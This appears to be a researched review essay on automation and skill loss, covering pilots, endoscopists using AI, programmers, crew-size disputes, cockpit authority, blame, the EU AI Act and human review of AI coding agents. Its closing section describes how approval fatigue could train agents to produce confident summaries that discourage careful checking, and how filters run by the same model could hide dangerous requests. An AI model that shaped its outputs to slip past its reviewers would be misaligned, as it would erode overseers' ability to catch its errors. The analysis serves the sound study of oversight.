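Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in good weather. They had not selected the flight director's approach mode, so the flight director didn't prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They switched the flight director off and continued. The pilot should have been able to recover, but the aircraft swung about its path and lost too much speed, and its tail struck the runway. Investigators found that the pilot's inadequate hand-flying contributed significantly to the accident.

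Some researchers doubt that such cases are typical. Puentes (2011), in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, compared voluntary incident reports from pilots of traditional and advanced cockpits and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that skills haven't declined, because a pilot who flies badly without noticing won't file a report. Sikora, Hanusch and Hari studied the official reports on three accidents in which crews lost control of the aircraft, and point to problems with leadership and teamwork. Three accidents are too few to show what usually goes wrong, but they show that a crew can have problems other than poor handling.

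In *Ergonomics and Cognition in Manual and Automated Flight*, Martins, Martins and Soares question whether any decline in hand-flying is the root cause of handling accidents. They argue that an investigation that stops at pilot error will always recommend more training and may miss the underlying problem. They are inconsistent on this, since they also claim that Air France 447 needed only one pilot who knew how to fly by hand.

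The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, fits both sides fairly well. It treats the loss of hand-flying skill as a potential weakness, but adds that accident and incident reports link errors in abnormal situations to poor cognitive skills. For example, a pilot who pulls the nose up in a stall makes a handling error, but probably because he or she misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, so more practice at smooth steering would do little to prevent it.

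### Endoscopists after AI arrived

A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the large bowel. Doctors judge its quality partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied several centres where doctors had begun to use AI regularly to help find adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI before it was introduced with those done without AI afterwards.

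The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Older patients and men have more adenomas, so the rate could also fall if more of the patients examined were younger or female. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and found that the odds of detecting an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before. The unadjusted rates give an odds ratio of about 0.73, so changes in patients' age and sex don't explain the fall.

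The cause remains disputed because the study was observational. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that the study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in doctors' effort, the mix of cases or other conditions. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's researchers, called the result a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the reason (Rogelberg, 2025).

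When a doctor working without AI misses a growth, it is equally serious for the patient whether the cause is over-reliance or lost skill, but the two would need different remedies. Doctors used to AI prompts may look less hard when the system is off, and a reminder might be enough to correct this. Doctors who can no longer recognise a subtle growth would need to practise. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking doctors to assess the same recorded examinations before and after they start using AI. Following centres without AI over the same months would also show whether detection was falling for some unrelated reason.

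### Learning with AI

In 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised study of programmers who had to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) report in *Managing the Human Fallback* that programmers who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code without help. Gan and Gan add that the outcome varied with how people used the AI, so the study doesn't show that AI help always harms learning.

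The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But the programmers were learning something new, so the result is about never-skilling and doesn't show how quickly an experienced programmer forgets. Singh and colleagues describe a similar pattern among high school students who had an AI tutor without safeguards. The students solved more problems while they had the tutor, then scored below classmates who had never used it.

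In customer support, by contrast, AI help seems to have improved workers' skills. A study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that it raised productivity, mostly among less experienced staff. When software outages cut off the AI, staff who had used it kept some of their gains, which suggests they had learned something lasting from it.

Even if AI is always available, programmers still need the skills that suffered in Shen and Tamkin's study. According to Singh and colleagues, about three-quarters of new code at Google now comes from AI and goes to engineers for approval, and an engineer who can't read or debug code can't usefully approve it. Code reviewers need to find AI's mistakes every day, whereas a pilot may go a whole career without needing to take over from a failed autopilot.

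### Keeping skills through practice

The most direct remedy is to let pilots fly by hand more often, which the FAA began encouraging airlines to do in 2013. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who train to use automation also keep their manual flying skills, and wasn't well placed to find out how often they fly by hand. Airlines were also slow to change. In a 2019 survey by IATA, the airlines' trade association, only 36% of pilots said their company's policy supported hand-flying without restrictions, AirlineRatings reports.

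The 2022 circular asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and sometimes the entire flight. It advises pilots to practise with different combinations of the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle, including all three off, and says the captain should decide when conditions are suitable. The advice isn't binding, but the FAA still lists it as active. Some pilots doubt that much has improved. In October 2026, Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, told The New Indian Express that pilots were gradually losing their hand-flying skills.

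Practising on passenger flights carries some risk, as the East Midlands accident shows. Ebbatson's pilots called the choice a "catch 22", because switching off the automation raises their workload and may take the aircraft outside its limits, but leaving it on lets their skills decay. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that hand-flying a familiar route in good weather gives pilots practice in steering but little in diagnosing a faulty instrument.

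Simulators avoid the risk and can produce rare faults on demand. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain thinking skills. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical trainees learned specific skills better through deliberate practice in simulation than through traditional clinical training. But the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study who said they practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which wouldn't prepare pilots for a new one. The FAA has the same worry and wants airlines to include unexpected situations. It suggests, for example, a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, with no flight director, automatic thrust or help from controllers.

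Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, without scientific evidence for them. But regulators do set minimums for other kinds of practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an annual test of the skill itself, whereas minimum numbers of shifts or landings only ensure a chance to practise.

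Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots could keep their thinking skills by following the automation more actively, for example by working out the next step before the computer takes it. They doubt this would be easy, because people have trouble concentrating on a system that seldom fails.

Hospitals and companies that use AI are trying other forms of practice. Some require people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before they see its answer. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI, according to Singh and colleagues. Google DeepMind has proposed, for a similar purpose, that AI agents should sometimes pass work to people. These measures are too new for anyone to know whether they preserve skills over a career.

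### What a firm should pay to keep a skill

Singh and colleagues built a two-period model to work out when a firm should leave some work to people who do it worse than its AI. Doing so lowers output now, but the practice builds the skill that the firm will need if the AI fails later.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the AI gets 95% of tasks right when it works, and an employee gets 75% right. Giving the employee a tenth of the work costs the firm 2 percentage points of accuracy (a tenth of the 20-point gap). Without this practice, the employee's accuracy would fall to 55%, so practice is worth 20 points whenever the AI is down. If p is the share of the time that the AI is down, and each period has the same amount of work, practice pays when:

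20p > 2(1 − p)

Practice is worthwhile if the AI is down more than about 9% of the time, which would make it very unreliable. But if an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, practice is worthwhile even when the AI is down only 1% of the time. So a firm can sensibly let clerical skills lapse, while an airline can sensibly pay to keep its pilots in practice even though its automation is far more reliable.

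In the full model, a firm whose employees can't leave gives the most practice to its least skilled people, because they have the most room to improve. If employees can change jobs, the firm may instead favour its more skilled people, who prefer employers that build their skills. A more reliable AI needs a fallback less often, but people in the model learn best from a system that mostly works and occasionally fails. A firm may therefore invest most in practice when its AI is moderately reliable.

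Gan and Gan modelled people who check work alongside an automated checker and whose skill helps even while the checker is working. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to find, so the organization gains less from paying for their practice. The table compares the least and most informative checkers in the paper's numerical example.

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
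|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, the organization stops routine practice altogether. Its managers foresee the loss of skill but still find this the cheapest policy on average. If regulators required at least 50% of errors to be detected during any failure, the organization's cost would rise by about 15% with the best checker and would not rise with the less informative ones.

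Training after the failure begins may come too late. Suppose an organization needs one unit of skill, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to take effect. Its skill will lose 10% three times before the training takes effect, so it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. Accepting more false alarms can help in the meantime. In Gan and Gan's example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, though people then spend time on much more work that turns out to be fine.

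Both sets of figures are illustrative. They depend heavily on the rate of forgetting, which neither model takes from measurements of a real workforce. The models do show that a firm may knowingly let a skill decline even though others would bear much of the harm. In Gan and Gan's example, an organization that pays less than a few per cent of the cost of its errors invests nothing in skill. That gives regulators a reason to require practice or testing when a failure would mostly hurt outsiders.

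### When losing a skill is acceptable

People have rightly stopped learning many skills. Hardly any drivers can start a car with a hand crank, and hardly any will ever need to. One test of whether a loss matters is whether anyone will need the skill again, and how soon. If people would need it before they could relearn it or get help from someone who has it, somebody has to stay in practice.

A pilot who takes over from a fail-passive autopilot at 50 feet must already be able to land, because there is no time to learn. Navigating by radio beacon is less urgent, because a crew that loses its map can usually ask a controller with radar for headings. Fewer people therefore need to keep this skill, as long as crews can reach them and recognise when to ask for help. Noticing a faulty instrument is harder to delegate, because a crew that misses the fault won't ask for help.

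For endoscopists, how much lost skill matters depends on how often they work without AI. As an invented example, suppose AI raises the detection rate by six percentage points when it is on, but the unaided rate falls by six points because doctors rely on it. Patients as a group gain if doctors use AI in more than half of examinations. If AI is always on, the lost skill matters only during breakdowns, when a hospital could postpone most examinations until the system works again. A hospital with AI in only some rooms would harm the patients examined in the others.

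People need the skills for checking a machine's work even when the machine is running normally. A programmer who approves AI-written code, for example, reads code every day, however rarely the AI breaks down. The skill of reading code becomes unnecessary only if the firm stops relying on people to find the errors.

Estimates of how soon people could relearn a skill usually assume that they once had it. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying applies only to pilots who first mastered it, and might not hold if training put less emphasis on these skills. Experienced pilots might recover the skill in a few simulator sessions. If a whole generation learned to fly mainly by managing computers, airlines would have to teach it from the beginning and find people who could still teach it.

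## How design goals decide who does what

A skill can also fall out of use because the job disappears. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer, who looked after the fuel, electrical power and other systems. Manufacturers automated or simplified much of that work, airlines stopped carrying the engineer, and the two pilots took on the rest. Reducing workload affects the operator's comfort, but also how many operators there are, how much authority they have and who takes the blame when something fails.

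### From three crew members to two

American regulations tie the size of a flight crew to workload. The minimum flight crew rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires enough people for safe operation, considering each person's workload, how easily they can operate the controls and the kind of flying. Appendix D of the code (2011) lists the jobs that count towards workload, from steering and navigation to command decisions, and ten factors that affect it, including the simplicity of the controls, the amount of monitoring and the degree of automation. A manufacturer can therefore justify a smaller crew either by removing tasks or by making them easier.

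The manufacturer's design usually fixes the crew size from the outset, according to the FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), and tests then check the predicted workload. One common method, time-line analysis, divides the time that tasks take by the time available. Suppose the busiest minute of an approach contains 90 seconds of work. Three people have 180 seconds between them, so they are busy half the time. If automation removes 30 seconds of work, two people can do the remaining 60 seconds and are still busy half the time, so the automation has replaced a crew member without reducing the workload of the other two.

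This was the main issue in a dispute over the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, which the FAA approved for a crew of two in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout.

McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, set out the arguments for and against a third crew member. ALPA said a third person added safety when the workload rose unexpectedly and could help look for other aircraft. It also said automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added work. Manufacturers and airlines answered that a third person with little to do could get bored and distract the pilots.

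The FAA counted ten changes from the previous model as reducing workload, and nine of them removed something pilots used to do. The tenth was an integrated flight guidance system, which replaced the old autopilot and several other devices. Douglas, the manufacturer, concluded that the new system reduced workload, mainly because it required fewer observable actions. Two airline pilots told the task force they still had to monitor it. Douglas conceded that time-line analysis didn't measure mental workload, so the method would show less work when a task was removed but miss much of the monitoring that replaced it.

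The accident record didn't settle the dispute either. Boeing's analysis found that aircraft with two-person crews had a better safety record. A critic at Western Airlines reclassified the accidents according to the causes official investigators had found, and concluded that aircraft with three-person crews had the better record. The task force judged the record of two-person crews at least as good and concluded that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same conclusion about the designs of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to testing.

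McLucas and colleagues also expected the pilot's role to change significantly over the next 20 years, and asked for research into better workload measures. But in 1993 the FAA still relied mostly on pilots' structured opinions and on comparisons with an aircraft already in service. Such comparisons work well for small changes, but each approved cockpit can become the standard for the next, so over several generations crews could lose many tasks without anyone testing the total change.

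The FAA wrote in 1993 that each crew member's tasks should ensure "continuous involvement and awareness", which is close to what Billings wanted. But the regulation's list of workload factors is mostly about having too much to do, so an operator with almost nothing to do would score well on most of them.

### One pilot in cruise

By time-line analysis, cruise is the easiest part of a flight to give to one person. If a minute of cruise contains six seconds of work, a pilot flying alone is busy 10% of the time. This measure leaves out most of what the second pilot contributes in cruise, which is checking the first pilot's decisions and being there if something goes wrong.

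Long flights carry extra pilots so that each pilot can rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one of two pilots would rest during cruise while the other flew alone. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbus was working with airlines and regulators to see whether two pilots could safely replace three on long flights. An international body representing planemakers had also asked ICAO for a plan to allow flights with one pilot at the controls during non-critical periods.

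Airbus argues that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better, according to Travel Tomorrow. ATI (2021), the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute, wrote that airliners flown by a single pilot for the whole flight would need automation to reduce the pilot's workload at busy times and to take control if the pilot became incapacitated. It also quoted a NASA director who wondered whether single-pilot airliners were a step towards airliners with no pilot.

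The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. For the *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus simulators. In the version they tested, the resting pilot was away for up to 150 minutes.

The researchers found several problems that a workload score would miss. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot came back. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the resting pilot may not be able to help immediately. The procedure barred the waking pilot from acting or making decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants in one experiment found this difficult to follow. Healthy pilots average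 a little over two hours between toilet breaks, which is less than the 150 minutes.

A pilot can also collapse, and in one simulation a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. The researchers found that existing sensors were less accurate than a copilot, who can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask questions. According to the FAA's 1993 figures, pilot incapacitation led to 212 deaths in private and charter flying between January 1980 and July 1989, all on flights with a single pilot. In all 51 cases on airliners, the other pilot took over and recovered the aircraft normally. The light aircraft had nothing like Garmin's emergency Autoland, which could now save some of them, so the figures are strong evidence for having a backup but weaker evidence that it has to be a person.

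Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is not the same as showing that eMCO is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would support the lone pilot, so they could assess only the technology they knew about. In their experiment on waking and fatigue, crews that had to end the rest period early handled an engine fire as well as other crews. However, the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

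Air France 447 crashed with a second pilot in the cockpit, so having a colleague there doesn't guarantee safety. But the aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. If the only other pilot had been asleep, he might still have been groggy by then.

After the study, EASA decided to concentrate on using new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots, and to consider smaller crews only after the technology had proved its benefit there. According to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*, the agency doesn't expect to decide on smaller crews until the end of the decade. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it is meanwhile moving towards specific requirements for AI in different parts of aviation.

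Pilots' unions also want the technology to support two pilots. IFALPA, their international federation, told ICAO that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but can't compensate for a missing pilot. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. Its announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, quotes the head of a flight attendants' union, who called the proposals "cost-cutting dressed up as progress".

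The savings may be smaller than this suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, for example by letting a crew of two work longer flights. The unions have jobs at stake and the manufacturers have sales, but their safety concerns can still be sincere, as McLucas and colleagues pointed out about the earlier dispute.

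In a move toward the unions' position, the FAA said on September 28, 2026, that it would stop letting one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that, with a single pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. The comparison suggests that removing a person from a cockpit built for two is riskier than designing it for one from the start. It doesn't show that a single pilot is always riskier than two, because the FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board and also found poor training and falsified records.

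### Airbus, Boeing and the last word

Reducing the crew changes how many people make decisions, but designers also choose whether a pilot can overrule the aircraft. On an Airbus A320, the flight control computers normally prevent the aircraft from banking more than 67 degrees or, with the flaps retracted, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel resists once the aircraft banks more than about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

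Airbus's design lets a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling or breaking up. Boeing's lets the pilot exceed a limit in an emergency when that is the least bad option. Supporters of Boeing's approach can point to the China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet off San Francisco in 1985. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice what the aircraft was designed for, and landed the damaged plane with nobody killed. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made that recovery impossible. A supporter of Airbus could reply that a limit on banking might have prevented the dive.

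A hard limit can act wrongly when its data are wrong. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight control computers false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The computers pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people, and the captain reported that pulling back on the stick seemed at first to have no effect. Hard limits can also stop working when a pilot most needs them, as they did on Air France 447 after the airspeed readings failed.

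Boeing hasn't always given pilots final authority in practice. In 2018 and 2019, software on the 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. Pilots could stop it with a pair of switches, but Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the crew in the first crash had no way of knowing what was pushing the nose down, which made their authority to overrule it of little use.

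Pilots care about this kind of authority even when nobody asks about it directly. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward sent a questionnaire in 1998 to 2,909 Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large American airline and received 562 usable replies. The pilots rated 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
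| I use automation mainly because it helps me get the job done | 3.84 |
| Automation frees me to concentrate on managing the flight | 3.79 |
| I am concerned about losing my flying skills | 3.43 |
| Things still happen that surprise me | 3.37 |
| I sometimes feel more like a "button pusher" than a pilot | 2.67 |

The researchers then looked for patterns in how pilots answered the statements. The strongest pattern separated favourable statements from unfavourable ones. The second separated statements about the pilot's direct relationship with the aircraft from those about managing it through automation, and seemed to concern the pilot's authority. This surprised the researchers, who hadn't written the statements to measure authority. But the pattern accounted for only 12% of the variation, and calling it "authority" was their interpretation. Only about a fifth of the pilots replied. All of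 them flew Boeings, so the survey can't show whether Airbus pilots feel differently.

Captains were less convinced than first officers that automation reduced their total workload. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that automation covers more of a first officer's job, while a captain is still responsible for the whole flight. They caution that captains also had more experience, which could explain the difference.

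Pilots with more hours on automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation, but total flying hours made little difference. Similarly, the 1981 task force had noticed that pilots who were used to a crew of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots who were used to two didn't. So pilots' current opposition to flying alone might fade with experience, though that wouldn't make it wrong, because people can also get used to a real risk.

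### Who takes the blame

Billings wanted pilots to have control that matched their legal responsibility for the flight. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines what happens when people are held responsible for systems they don't fully control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where much of the public discussion centred on the operators' mistakes.

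A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how this can happen. A test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and relied on the operator behind the wheel to step in. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

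The operator bore some blame, since Uber had told her to watch the road. But Uber had given her the kind of monotonous job that research had warned about since 1951, and the NTSB criticized the company's safety procedures. Punishing only the operator gives the company little reason to design a better job, though it does give the next operator a reason to pay attention.

Removing the operator also removes the person most likely to be blamed. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, the regulator investigated the company and the company recalled its software. Simplifying the task also matches responsibility more closely to control, because the operator is actually steering. The match is incomplete, though, because a pilot who accurately follows a faulty guidance cue may still have to explain why the aircraft missed the runway.

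### A legal duty to oversee AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, notice when something is wrong, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the law generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, much as two pilots check each other.

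These duties haven't taken effect yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The article lists what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no test of whether a person with a normal workload can do it. American aviation rules at least require a manufacturer to show that the crew can handle the work, although the measures miss a lot. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue that AI oversight rules in general take little account of whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. A company could therefore satisfy the article's wording by appointing a person who can press "stop" but has no time to work out when to press it, and who could easily become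 a moral crumple zone.

### Supervising AI agents

Software engineers are already moving from doing the work to overseeing it. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

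Suppose an engineer submitted 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now submits 4,500. A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need nine hours to read one day's code. Engineers must therefore skim, rely on automatic tests or have other AI systems do some of the reviewing. As with the flight engineer, the company has used the time saved on writing, in this case to produce more code, and the people who remain are as busy as before.

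In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't show how much control people have, because steering could mean working out the design of a program or typing one sentence of instructions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents make their users worse at overseeing them. The same person has to use the agent for their own work and guard against its mistakes. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People get tired of the requests and begin to approve them without thinking. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills needed to spot errors.

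The researchers also describe a risk that Bainbridge's plant operators didn't face. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage careful checking. The users' lapses would then affect the next version of the system as well as the current decision.

This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer little direct evidence that it is happening. They rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of losing focus, and early studies, such as one that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

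They propose changes to both the software and the job. An agent could have users record their own view before seeing its recommendation, or have them name the assumption behind an important approval. Companies could plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, and give those who miss them a break or more training. Airport security already does something like this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners check. Companies could also rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and give the final approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it.

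One objection to adding checks is that they interrupt people more, and people will answer these by reflex too. Mitchell and colleagues accept that constant approvals cause fatigue, so some of their proposals reduce the number of approvals. An agent could act freely within set limits, have software check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and present related changes together. Anthropic's coding agent already has an "auto mode", which the company describes as a safer way to skip permissions.

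Whether fewer approvals are safer depends on how well the software chooses which ones to show. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous, and its user has an hour to review them. The user has 18 seconds for each and might catch the dangerous one 20% of the time. If software handles the routine requests and shows the user only ten, the user has six minutes for each and might catch the dangerous one 80% of the time. This is safer as long as the software includes the dangerous request among the ten more than a quarter of the time. But the user can no longer catch anything the software leaves out, and if the same AI model runs both the agent and the software that filters its requests, both may make the same mistakes.

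Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. They also reject the idea that better explanations will solve the problem, because busy people seldom read them closely and explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. The finding that Army aviators did worse with an explanatory display supports this.

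They are less convincing when they dispute the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown AI to be that reliable, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable. But they don't address the possibility that reviewers will eventually cause more errors than they prevent, which can happen well before an agent is perfect. Whether it has happened depends on the task, and a company can find out only by recording what its reviewers catch and what they get wrong.

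Such records can also be used against the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review or stop disagreeing with the agent, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the company counts disagreements can disagree with the agent just to appear attentive.

The researchers also want companies to drop targets that reward volume, since an engineer whose manager counts finished work has a reason to approve quickly. This may be the hardest change for companies to accept, because careful review would take away some of the extra output that led them to adopt the agents.
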